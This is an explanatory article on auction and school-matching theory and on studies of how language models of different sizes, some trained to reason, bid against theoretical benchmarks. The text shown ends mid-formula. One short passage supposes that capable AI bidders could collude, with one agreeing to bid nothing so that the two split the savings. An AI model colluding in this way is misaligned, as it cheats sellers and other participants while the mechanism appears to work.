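# How reasoning training and model size change the way language models play in auctions and matching

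## Auctions, matching rules and what theory predicts

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for allocating things among people who each know something the organiser does not, such as what a radio licence is worth to them or which school they would like for their child. A set of these rules, called a mechanism, turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation and, where money changes hands, into payments. Economists began designing mechanisms for real markets in the 1990s, with auctions of radio spectrum and a reform of the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in hospital jobs. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, lists later applications, from generating electricity to swapping donated goods between food banks.

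Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a new kind of participant in auctions and matching. A person can tell a model what an item is worth to them and let it bid, or describe what they want in a school and let it submit the ranking. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) point out in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that such agents resemble neither the idealised players of economic theory nor the human subjects economists have tested it on. They may follow instructions more consistently than people do, but their choices can depend on the prompt and the model. Researchers can measure whether larger models, or models trained to reason before they answer, play closer to theory, because the best action can be worked out exactly in a few simple mechanisms.

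### The second-price auction

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey described the format in 1961, but Li notes that stamp dealers had used it to sell to collectors as early as 1893.

Take a bidder to whom the item is worth $40, and suppose she wonders whether to bid $50 to improve her chances. What happens depends on the highest rival bid. If that bid is below $40, both of her candidate bids win and both pay the same price, since the rival's bid sets it. If it is above $50, both lose. The choice matters only when the rival bid falls between the two. At a rival bid of $45, bidding $40 loses and costs nothing, while bidding $50 wins an item worth $40 for $45. So the higher bid buys extra victories only where victory is a loss. Bidding below value fails in the mirror-image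 way, by giving up wins that would have paid. Her profit in each case, in dollars:

| Highest rival bid | She bids 30 | She bids 40 (her value) | She bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, no number is larger than the one in the middle column. Brown University's course notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) give the general argument. If a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is p, winning is worth v − p. A bid of v wins whenever this would be a gain and loses whenever it would be a loss.

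Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a dominant strategy. The second-price auction is an unusually clean test because an experimenter can score a $33 bid from someone who values the item at $40 as a departure from the best strategy without knowing what the bidder believed about her rivals.

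The argument assumes that each bidder has a private value, known to her and specific to her. If the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder has only a noisy estimate, winning is a sign that the winner's estimate was too high (the "winner's curse"), and the best bid has to allow for this.

### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. Bidding her full value guarantees zero profit, so a sensible bidder bids less, which economists call bid shading. Each dollar of shading adds a dollar to the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning by an amount that depends on rivals' bids, so no strategy is dominant. Economists usually compare bids with an equilibrium bid, which is the best bid for a bidder when all the others also follow the equilibrium rule.

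Suppose a first-price auction has n bidders whose private values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (n − 1)/n of her value. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) proves this by assuming that all but one bidder follow the rule and finding the remaining bidder's best bid.

A bid of z beats a given rival when (n − 1)/n times the rival's value is less than z, that is, when the rival's value is below nz/(n − 1). With uniform values, the probability of this is nz/(n − 1) itself. Beating all n − 1 rivals has that probability raised to the power n − 1, so the expected profit is

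(nz/(n − 1))^(n−1) × (v − z).

The constant does not affect where the maximum lies, which leaves z^(n−1) × (v − z) to maximise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(n − 1) z^(n−2) (v − z) − z^(n−1) = 0.

Dividing by z^(n−2) gives (n − 1)(v − z) = z, so z = v(n − 1)/n. A bidder whose rivals use this rule therefore does best by using it too.

With three bidders the fraction is two thirds, so a bidder with a value of 30 should bid 20. If values run from 0 to 60, a bid of 20 wins when both rivals have values below 30, which happens one time in four. The profit from winning is 10, so the expected profit is 2.50. A bid of 15 would earn 15 if it won, but it wins only 14 percent of the time, for an expected profit of 2.11. A bid of 25 wins 39 percent of the time and yields 1.95 on average. Expected profit changes little close to the predicted bid. A bid of 22, a tenth too high, still yields 2.42,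 a loss of about 3 percent.

The equilibrium bid of 20 is less firmly justified than the bid of 40 in the second-price example, because the best bid here depends on how the rivals bid. If both rivals bid only a quarter of their values, neither could ever bid more than 15, and a bidder who had worked this out would bid slightly over 15 and win every time. Measured against equilibrium, that excellent bid would count as an error of nearly 5. When several copies of one model bid against each other and all bid low, we therefore cannot tell from the distance from equilibrium alone whether they miscalculated or correctly guessed how their rivals would bid.

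*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses both formulas as benchmarks and compares language models with people across seven auction settings. To put the settings on one scale, it uses a scaled deviation (SMAD), which is the mean absolute gap between actual and predicted bids as a percentage of the average predicted bid. In the example with values from 0 to 60, the average predicted bid is 20, so if bids differ from the prediction by 2 on average, the SMAD is 10 percent.

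### The ascending clock and obvious strategy-proofness

Few people work through the table of cases above before they bid in a second-price sealed-bid auction. Standard theory predicts the same outcome in an ascending clock auction, where the price starts low and rises, and each bidder decides at every price whether to stay or quit for good. The last bidder left buys at the price where the last rival quit, so choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid.

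With human bidders, the two formats produce different outcomes. In a 1987 experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, which Li recounts, subjects knew exactly what a virtual prize was worth to them and played 30 auctions in a row. The final price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76 percent of clock auctions but in no more than 20 percent of sealed-bid auctions, and practice did not close the gap.

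*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation. When the clock stands at $30, the bidder who values the item at $40 gets zero if she quits. If she stays and plans to quit at $40, the worst she can get is also zero. At $41, quitting still gets her zero, and staying can only win her the item at a loss. She can make both decisions without considering what her rivals will do. In the sealed-bid version, a bid of $50 might win the item for $10, while a bid of $40 might lose and earn nothing, so the higher bid can look better if she compares its best outcome with the lower bid's worst. To see that it is no better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

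Formally, a strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player could first deviate from it, the best possible outcome of deviating is no better than the worst possible outcome of following the strategy. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful play is obviously dominant. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent who cannot reason about hypothetical cases could still recognise as dominant.

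He also ran a larger experiment, with 144 subjects in groups of four. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 in sealed-bid auctions and $3.19 in clock auctions. In the next five, the average differences were $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, given that the winner's expected profit was about $4 if everyone played the dominant strategy. A similar gap appeared in a task without bidding, in which subjects chose cash prizes. When they took turns picking, 7 percent of games ended away from the predicted outcome, compared with 36 percent when they submitted ranked lists in advance.

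Researchers still disagree about why the clock helps people. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the clock*, separated the differences between the two formats and found no significant effect of bidding step by step, the feature Li's theory relies on. Almost all of the improvement came from differences in the feedback bidders received, which in theory should not matter. In a version of the clock for language models, from *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), three models with values between $0 and $49 decide at each price whether to stay. They are not told when a rival has left, so that feedback cannot explain any improvement.

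According to Li, sealed-bid auctions are difficult because they require case-by-case reasoning. A language model that writes out the cases before answering has already done this reasoning. If Li is right, the advantage of the clock auction should shrink as models get better at reasoning.

### Deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism

School choice assigns places without prices. Each family submits a ranking of schools, and each school has a priority order over students. For example, a school might put siblings of current students first, then children within walking distance, and break ties by lottery. A mechanism then uses the rankings and priorities to assign students to schools.

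The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools used until 2005, considers students' choices in order. In the first round, each school looks only at the students who ranked it first and admits them by priority until it is full. These admissions are final. In the second round, the remaining students apply to their second choices, if those schools still have room, and so on down their lists.

Student-proposing deferred acceptance also starts with every student applying to her first choice, but schools hold applicants only provisionally. A rejected student applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the students it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. Places become final once no school rejects anyone.

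*Games of School Choice among Boston Students* (Ergin and Sönmez, 2003) gives an example of how the difference affects incentives. Three schools have one place each.

| Student | True ranking | | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | | A | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, C | | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | | C | 3, 1, 2 |

If all the students rank the schools truthfully under the Boston mechanism, students 1 and 3 apply first to A, which admits student 3. Student 2 applies to B and gets in. Student 1 then applies to B, where she has the highest priority, but B is already full, so she ends up at C, her last choice. She would have got into B if she had lied and ranked it first.

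Under deferred acceptance with truthful rankings, A holds student 3 and rejects student 1, as before. Student 1 then applies to B, and because B's place is still provisional, her priority counts: B takes her and releases student 2. Student 2 applies to A and displaces student 3, whom B also turns away and who goes to C. Student 1 has B without any scheming. Nor could a different ranking have got her A, since both other students stand ahead of her there. This holds in general. A student loses nothing at her second choice by trying for her first, so truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for students, provided that they may list as many schools as they like. (It is not one for schools, in markets where schools also act strategically.)

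Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, identified the flaw in the Boston rules and proposed deferred acceptance as one of two replacements. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, then examined how real families behaved under those rules. One parents' group advised its members to pair a popular first choice with a "safe" second one, and the city's own school guide suggested considering less popular schools. But 19 percent of the 15,135 students put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, which wastes the second choice. Of these students, 782 ended up with no place, and 63 of those would have had one if they had left the second school off. Strategic ranking can also hurt other students, as in the example, where student 1's lie sends student 2 from her first choice to her last. The harm to families who did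 not strategise was a critical argument in the city's decision to switch.

The truth-telling rate is the share of submitted rankings that equal the participant's true ranking. It measures good play under deferred acceptance but not under the Boston mechanism, where a language model that always reports honestly may serve its user badly. Ergin and Sönmez prove that the equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable matchings, those in which no student prefers a school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. Reaching a stable matching may well require a false ranking, as it does for student 1.

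People find a dominant strategy no easier to spot in matching than in a sealed-bid auction. Li reports that 17 percent of surveyed applicants to American hospital residencies said they had not submitted an honest ranking, even though the residency match uses deferred acceptance and its organisers recommend honest rankings. Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for arbitrary priorities, so Zhu and colleagues chose priority orders for which one exists. This let them compare full rankings with a series of yes-or-no questions. Studies of language models also use other matching rules, including top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.

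### Size, reasoning training and reasoning budget

"A better model" can mean at least three things. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Reasoning training is a stage of training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out long attempts at problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. The result is called a reasoning model. The reasoning budget is the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, a model may write before answering. A user can often change a model's reasoning budget, but a different size or different training requires a different model.

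Model size, reasoning training and the reasoning budget could plausibly affect bidding differently. A large model may remember from textbooks that bidders should bid their value in a second-price auction. Reasoning training might let a smaller model derive the two-thirds rule that it does not remember, but a tight limit on reasoning length might cut it off halfway through the derivation.

Published comparisons tend to change several factors at once, such as model size, reasoning training and the amount of computation before each bid. Shah and colleagues test three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one reasoning model (GPT-5-mini) and one small model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters). GPT-5-mini differs from GPT-4o in its training, its computation before each bid and its generation. If it bids better, any of these could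 be the cause. The small Llama model also comes from a different developer than the three large ones. Isolating the effect of size would require models of several sizes with the same training. Isolating the effect of reasoning training would require one base model with and without it, using equal computation. The effect of computation is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can vary it by changing a setting on a single model.

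The line between models that reason first and models that do not is blurry in practice. Zhu and colleagues use models without extended reasoning, but ask each for a short plan before it bids, and the typical plan is 68 words long. They also chose models that make enough mistakes to study, and they state that their results do not rank current systems. Error rates from such a study show how mistakes respond to a change in the rules or the prompt, but are weak evidence of how common mistakes are among the strongest models.

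### Two expectations about more capable agents

One might expect more capable agents to play as theory predicts. The calculations above are elementary, and an agent that can do them has no reason to bid $50 for something worth $40. Li argues that designers can rely more confidently on classical game theory when mechanisms are simple, because people then respond correctly to incentives. Capable agents might respond correctly even in complicated mechanisms, which would let designers rely on the theory there too. Consistent with this expectation, the reasoning model in Shah and colleagues' panel bid almost exactly at the benchmark in the private-value auctions where it produced usable data.

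The other expectation is that an agent capable of seeing why truthful bidding is safe may also see how to gain by colluding. A dominant strategy is best among the actions that the mechanism lists, and the proofs leave out any others. Li says in a footnote that his framework takes the mechanism to be the entire interaction, so agents cannot pay or harm one another afterwards. When they can, he adds, there is often no dominant strategy. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction have values of $40, $30 and $10. If all bid truthfully, the first wins and pays $30. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first pays only $10, and the two can divide the $20 saved.

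Under the Boston mechanism, the two expectations lead to the same prediction, that a capable agent will often submit a false ranking, because that is often its best reply. They differ in strategy-proof mechanisms, where a capable agent should bid truthfully if it can only submit a bid, but might not if it can also message its rivals.

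## Private-value auctions: bids by small, large and reasoning models

When each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, theory gives an exact benchmark bid, so researchers can measure how far a model's bid is from it. The first version of *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the auction study introduced above, tested only GPT-4 models, which played 15 rounds in a row and reflected on the results after each one. The September 2026 version compares five models in one-off auctions and finds very wide gaps between small, large and reasoning models.

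### Five models under the same rules

Three bidders, all copies of one model, compete for a prize. A program draws each bidder's value from $0 to $49, with every amount equally likely, and sends each bidder a separate prompt. The prompt contains the rules, the range, the bidder's own value and an instruction to maximise expected profit in its only chance to bid. The bidder writes a plan of up to 100 words and then names a bid in steps of 10 cents. No information carries over from one auction to the next. Most models made about 90 bids in each format, and GPT-4o made at least 270.

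The error measure is the scaled deviation. If bid number k is b_k and theory predicts b*_k, then over K bids

SMAD = 100 × [(1/K) Σ |b_k − b*_k|] ÷ E[b*],

where E[b*] is the average predicted bid. Suppose bidders with values of $12, $24 and $36 take part in a first-price auction, where the two-thirds rule predicts bids of $8, $16 and $24. They actually bid $10, $15 and $30, so they miss by $2, $1 and $6, or $3 on average. Values from 0 to 49 average $24.50, which makes the average predicted bid $16.33 and the SMAD 18 percent. In a second-price auction the average predicted bid is $24.50, and the same $3 gap would give a SMAD of 12 percent.

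The table shows the results of Shah and colleagues, with each percentage converted back into an average gap in dollars.

| Bidders | First-price SMAD | Average gap | Second-price SMAD | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | $6.23 | 54.9% | $13.45 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | $4.50 | 8.7% | $2.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | $3.93 | 9.7% | $2.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | $4.42 | 3.0% | $0.74 |
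| GPT-5-mini | 0.08% | $0.01 | 0.20% | $0.05 |
| Humans | 24.8% | – | 5.7% | – |

GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model, misses the benchmark by less than the 10-cent bidding step in both auction formats. Llama-3-8B, the small model, misses the second-price benchmark by more than half of the average value.

The differences among the three large models are much less certain. GPT-4o's second-price error is 8.7 percent at the standard temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), but 14.8 percent at a lower temperature and 12.9 percent at a higher one. In another pair of runs with the standard rules and temperature, the error was 11.8 percent for GPT-4o and 5.0 percent for Gemini. Ninety bids may also provide less information than ninety independent ones would. At the same temperature, Zhu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the plans models wrote before sealed bids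 were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model for the same value. Noise on this scale could easily change the order of GPT-4o and Claude, but it could not close the gap between either of them and GPT-5-mini.

Practice does not seem to help GPT-4o. When it played 15 first-price auctions in a row and saw the results, its average error was 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions, the error rose from 12.8 to 14.5 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Li's human subjects, by contrast, reduced their sealed-bid errors considerably over ten rounds.

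### What the errors cost

SMAD measures distance from the predicted bid, which is only loosely related to money lost. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of $30 who faces two truthful rivals gives up about 1 percent of her expected profit if she bids $2 too low. She loses only the rare auctions in which the highest rival bid falls between $28 and $30, and those would have earned her little. If she bids $13 too low, she gives up about 40 percent. GPT-4o's second-price errors would therefore cost a user very little, while Llama-3-8B's would cost a lot.

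First-price errors as large as those of the three large models are more costly. In the earlier example with a value of $30 and a predicted bid of $20, bidding a quarter too much ($25) cuts expected profit from $2.50 to $1.95.

Might the high first-price bids be a sensible answer to rivals who also bid high? Distance from equilibrium cannot settle this, but a short calculation can, provided that the rivals bid a roughly constant share of their values. If each rival bids a fraction f of value, a bid of z beats both with probability (z/49f)², so the expected profit is

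(z/49f)² × (v − z).

The fraction f affects only the constant, so the best bid is still two thirds of v, unless that is more than the rivals could ever bid. A copy of GPT-4o would therefore have done better by bidding two thirds of v, even against other copies that kept bidding too much. GPT-5-mini avoids this mistake.

### Bidding too high and bidding too low

People and models often err in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues set aside bids within 2 percent of the prediction and sorted the rest:

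| Bidders | First-price: within 2% | Rest: too low / too high | Second-price: within 2% | Rest: too low / too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6% | 32 / 68 | 27% | 8 / 92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 82 / 18 | 4% | 94 / 6 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 14 / 86 | 31% | 81 / 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1% | 2 / 98 | 27% | 33 / 67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 10 / 90 | 74% | 100 / 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | – | 99% | one bid, too low |

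The human second-price figures come from a 1993 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, in which 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent at value and 6 percent below. Among the models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbids in second-price auctions.

GPT-4o errs in both auction formats because it bids a little below value in each. Zhu and colleagues report that it bids 82 percent of value on average in first-price auctions, where the right share is 67 percent, and 88 percent in second-price auctions, where the right share is 100 percent. Its stated plan is usually the same in both, to bid a little below value. Llama-3-8B may also be using one rule for both formats, but with lower bids. Always bidding 43 percent of value would produce errors of about 36 percent in first-price auctions and 57 percent in second-price auctions, close to its actual 38 and 55, though other patterns could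 produce them too.

In a second-price auction, overbidding raises the seller's revenue above what theory predicts, and underbidding lowers it. A seller who simulated such an auction with GPT-4o would therefore expect to earn less than predicted, although with human bidders she would probably earn more.

The study also ran second-price auctions in which values share a common component, so a bidder with a high value can expect her rivals to have high values too. Each bidder still knows her own value, and bidding it is still a dominant strategy. All five models mostly underbid here, while 80 percent of the human deviations are overbids. GPT-5-mini's error is 1.4 percent, or about 33 cents, its largest in the private-value auctions. About one in six of its bids falls below the 2 percent band, and none falls above it.

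### Why a better player is a worse stand-in for people

Economists could save money by running experiments on models that err as people do. Shah and colleagues spent under $400 on their GPT-4o experiments and estimated that a comparable human study would cost roughly $15,000. Even a model whose errors differ from human errors in size and direction could be useful for pilot studies if the formats that are hard for people were also hard for the model.

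Kendall's rank correlation compares how humans and a model rank auction formats by the size of the errors they produce. The score is the number of format pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. GPT-4o has usable data for five private-value formats, which make ten pairs. Its ranking matches the human ranking on eight pairs and differs on two, for a score of 0.6. Claude and Gemini each score 0.67 over four formats. Llama-3-8B's ranking differs on every pair, for a score of −1.

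GPT-5-mini's correlation of −0.33 means very little, because the model has usable data in only three formats, with errors of 0.08, 0.20 and 1.4 percent. Whether it makes larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, depends on a difference of about four cents between two tiny averages. When the researchers resampled the data, the correlation was positive in 36 percent of draws. GPT-5-mini bids too accurately to be useful for this kind of pilot study, because a model that makes almost no errors cannot show which auction people will find difficult.

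In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) cites a similar result from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. In theory, the second player should accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers. Kitadai and colleagues (2024) found that language models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to the results of human experiments.

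The agreement between GPT-4o and people may also be misleading. Any bidder who bids the same share of value under both rules will deviate more in the first-price auction if that share is above 80 percent, and more in the second-price auction if it is below. GPT-4o tends to bid a little under value, so it would reproduce the human ordering of these two formats even if neither were harder for it. Llama-3-8B's reversed ordering could likewise come from bidding the same share under both rules, but one below 80 percent.

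The human benchmark also has problems. Shah and colleagues did not have the original bids, so they simulated them from published summary statistics. The human first-price data also come from auctions with five bidders, where the predicted bid is 80 percent of value. Bidding full value gives an error of 25 percent in that auction but 50 percent in an auction with three bidders. Humans and GPT-4o therefore have similar errors but bid differently. The human figure of 24.8 percent reflects bids close to full value, whereas GPT-4o's 27.6 percent, with three bidders, corresponds to bids about 15 percent below value.

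### The clock auctions that GPT-5-mini did not finish

In the clock version, the price rises by 50 cents at a time, and at each step the bidder must answer whether it will stay in. A bidder with a value of $34 may have to answer nearly 70 times. GPT-5-mini instead wrote out the dominant strategy and did not complete the procedure in any run, so the experiment recorded no bids from it.

These cells are missing data, not perfect scores, although an earlier version of the results table displayed unusable clock cells as 0.00. The gaps leave only three of the five formats in GPT-5-mini's rank correlation. Clock results for GPT-5-mini would be especially useful because Li's explanation implies that the clock should help a reasoning model less than other models. GPT-4o's error falls from 10.7 percent with sealed bids to 0.8 percent with an open clock and 0.5 percent when rivals' exits are hidden.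 GPT-5-mini has no clock figure to compare with its 1.4 percent error for sealed bids, though an error that small leaves little room for improvement.

The clock auctions also produced few usable bids for other models. The winner never quits, so an auction with three bidders reveals at most two exit prices. Claude has 46 usable bids with the open clock but two when exits are hidden, and Gemini has the reverse. Llama-3-8B has ten usable bids across both formats.

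Zhu and colleagues partly fill the gap. In their auctions, the clock helped older models greatly. The average bid of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was $5.30 below value with sealed bids and $0.30 below with the clock. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, bid exactly its value in the ordinary sealed-bid auction and quit the clock auction an average of $0.49 away from its value, about one price step. The clock therefore offered this model no advantage, which fits Li's explanation. Clock logs are easy to misread because they list bidders in the order in which they quit. An early analysis matched entries to bidders by position and overstated the newer models' errors about tenfold.

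### Newer models in second-price auctions

Other recent models now also bid close to value, as GPT-5 mini does. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same three-bidder second-price auction they had used for four older models. The average distance between bid and value was $3.20 for the older group and $0.03 for the newer one. Nearly all of the newer group's error comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were off by $0.12 on average. Recent models now have little difficulty with this auction when it uses the standard wording.

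The Vickrey auction still separates weaker models. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid auction with Vickrey's payment rule 30 times with each of two Meta models. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 auctions with Llama-4-Scout, but in only one with Llama-3.1-8B. The bidder who valued the item most won every auction with either model, so checking only who won would not have revealed this difference.

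The authors conclude that strategy-proofness depends on the model as well as on the mechanism. This describes the bids accurately, but the differences had little effect on outcomes in this experiment. The winner valued the item at $90, and in the paper's example the next-highest value is $65. Llama-3.1-8B's winning bids ranged from $75 to $100 and averaged about $1 below value. If the other bidders stayed near their own values, each of those bids won at the same price, so the inaccuracy cost the winner nothing. The 30 trials also seem to repeat a single problem, since Llama-4-Scout bid exactly $90 every time. They are weaker evidence than 30 auctions with different values.

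In the first run, Llama-4-Scout appeared to bid untruthfully because the program that extracted the bids took the first number in each response, which was often a step number in the model's reasoning. It no longer appeared to do so after the authors corrected the program and reran the experiment.

### Is reasoning training the cause?

Reasoning training may not explain GPT-5-mini's accuracy, because GPT-5-mini also differs from GPT-4o in generation and in the computation it does before each bid. The versions in the panel date from August 2024 (GPT-4o) and August 2025 (GPT-5-mini), and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either.

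The results for the newer models in Zhu and colleagues' study do not resolve the question. The closest comparison is between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, which occupy the same place in Google's range. 2.0 Flash bid $1.63 below value on average, and 2.5 Flash was off by 12 cents. But Google changed many things between the two models, and Zhu and colleagues state that their comparison does not identify the cause.

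Llama-4-Scout, which Meta does not present as a reasoning model, bid truthfully every time. So a model can bid its value in a second-price auction without specialised reasoning training, at least when it writes out some steps first. However, the agents in that experiment received a protocol whose name identifies the auction type, which may have prompted the textbook answer. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) examines small reasoning models that still lose value when they bid, so reasoning training does not guarantee good play.

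The second-price results are reasonably consistent with larger models bidding more accurately. Llama-3-8B has an error of 54.9 percent, Gemma 3 27B has 26.3 percent in a supplementary test by Shah and colleagues, and the three large models have less than 10 percent. But these models come from four developers, and the sizes of the last three are not public. The first-price results are less consistent with an effect of size. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have errors between 24 and 28 percent, and only GPT-5-mini is close to zero. Reasoning before the bid may matter more in first-price auctions, because deriving the two-thirds rule takes more work than recognising that one should bid one's value. The evidence for this is limited to one reasoning model and 87 bids.

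### When no textbook has the answer

Teo raises a different doubt about near-perfect play. A model may retrieve the solutions to well-known games, such as the auction with three bidders and uniform values, without working anything out, because they appear in textbooks, lecture notes and exam answers. Retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o must have been trained on the same formulas and still bid far from them. Something about GPT-5-mini made it apply formulas that were probably in both models' training text. But a model that applies a known formula could still struggle in an auction where no formula is available.

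*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Visa's research group, tests such a case. It puts one model in charge of a merchant that competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers. In each round, every customer collects sealed offers, each with a product configuration and a price, and takes the one it likes best. The winning seller receives the price it named. This is a first-price auction with the roles reversed, so asking for less wins more sales but earns less on each. The merchant knows its own costs but not the customers' tastes or its rivals' costs, and half of the customers change their tastes midway without notice.

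Claude Opus 4.6, the most profitable of 11 models, earned $2,976 over about 79 rounds, less than a third of what a merchant with perfect hindsight could have made. A fairer comparison is Thompson sampling, a simple learning algorithm that tries out offers and gradually favours those that succeed. It earned $1,426 while learning only whether each offer won. Nine of the 21 combinations of model and thinking setting earned less than Thompson sampling.

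Many of the losses came from charging too little. Profit correlated more closely with the margin per sale (0.99) than with the share of auctions won (0.88). Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78 percent of its auctions and Opus 4.6 won 68 percent, yet Opus earned more because it made $2.39 per sale against Gemini's $1.83. Underpricing is the seller's version of GPT-4o's mistake in first-price auctions, since both give up too much profit to win. The benchmark also requires a model to learn tastes and notice when they change, so its scores don't measure only how well a model chooses a margin.

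## Common-value auctions and the winner's curse that remains

GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in private-value auctions. Shah and colleagues also ran common-value auctions, like those in which companies bid to drill the same oil field, and report that even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors. Their percentages are hard to interpret because the published benchmark does not fit the auction they ran.

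### Why the winner has usually overestimated

In their design, a program draws a single value V between $20 and $29, with every amount equally likely. Each of three bidders sees a signal, which is V plus a separately drawn error between −$20 and $20. Each signal is right on average, but the highest of the three averages $10 above V. If higher signals lead to higher bids, the bidder with the highest signal wins. As *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026) explains, winning reveals that the other bidders had lower signals, so the winner should lower her estimate. She has to do this before bidding, since her bid matters only if she wins.

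Take a bidder who sees a signal of $40. Every value from $20 to $29 is equally likely to produce it, so before she thinks about her rivals, her best estimate is $24.50. Next she supposes that hers is the highest signal. If the value is V, a rival's signal falls below s with probability (s − V + 20)/40, and both rivals' signals do so with that probability squared. At s = 40 this is 1 if V is $20 but only 0.60 if V is $29, so low values are more consistent with winning. Weighting each value accordingly gives

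E[V | s is highest] = ∫ V (s − V + 20)² dV ÷ ∫ (s − V + 20)² dV,

with both integrals running from 20 to 29. At s = 40 the answer is $24.12.

The equilibrium bid in a second-price auction is slightly different. Raising a bid slightly changes the result only when the highest rival bid is almost equal to it, which in equilibrium means that rival has almost the same signal. The bidder should therefore bid the item's expected value given that she and one rival are tied for the highest signal.

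| Signal | Expected value from the signal alone | Expected value if the signal is highest | Second-price equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $22.50 | $21.25 | $21.67 |
| $20 | $24.50 | $23.65 | $24.06 |
| $30 | $24.50 | $23.98 | $24.24 |
| $40 | $24.50 | $24.12 | $24.31 |
| $45 | $27.00 | $26.93 | $26.96 |

In this design, 78 percent of signals fall between $9 and $40, and a signal in that range carries no information about V by itself. For a bidder with a signal of $40, winning lowers the estimate by only 38 cents. She can make the much larger correction, from $40 to $24.50, without thinking about rivals, just by noticing that the prompt gives $29 as the highest possible value.

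If all three bidders ignored this and bid their signals, the winner of a first-price auction would lose $10 on average. In a second-price auction, she would break even on average, because she would pay the middle signal, whose error averages zero.

### Results for the five models

Each common-value cell in Shah and colleagues' panel contains about 30 auctions, except GPT-4o's, which contain more than 90.

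| Bidders | First-price deviation | Second-price deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Humans | 47.6% | 18.2% |

GPT-5-mini deviates least, but still by much more than its 0.08 and 0.20 percent with private values. There is no sign that size helps. Llama-3-8B, which made by far the largest errors in the private-value auctions, is slightly closer to the first-price benchmark than any of the three large models.

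GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o depends partly on GPT-4o's temperature. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o's deviation is 60.0 percent at the standard temperature, 39.0 percent at a lower one and 42.9 percent at a higher one, with 30 auctions each at the lower and higher temperatures. The gap between the two models is 30 percentage points when GPT-4o runs at the standard temperature and 9 when it runs at the lower one.

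The human figures are even less certain. Shah and colleagues derived them from profits reported in older experiments, and they give an uncertainty band for the private-value figures but not for these. GPT-5-mini's apparent advantage over people in both formats is therefore weak evidence that it plays better.

### A benchmark that does not fit the auction

The main text of the paper describes the common-value measure as profit-based, but the appendix computes it from bids. For a signal x, error limit ε, n bidders and lowest possible value L, the appendix gives the first-price benchmark as

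b*(x) = x − ε + (2ε/(n + 1)) × exp[−(n/2ε)(x − L − ε)].

This formula applies to signals far enough from both ends of the value range, here at least $20 from each. The range is only $9 wide, so no signal qualifies. With the study's parameters the formula becomes

b*(x) = x − 20 + 10 × exp[−0.075(x − 40)].

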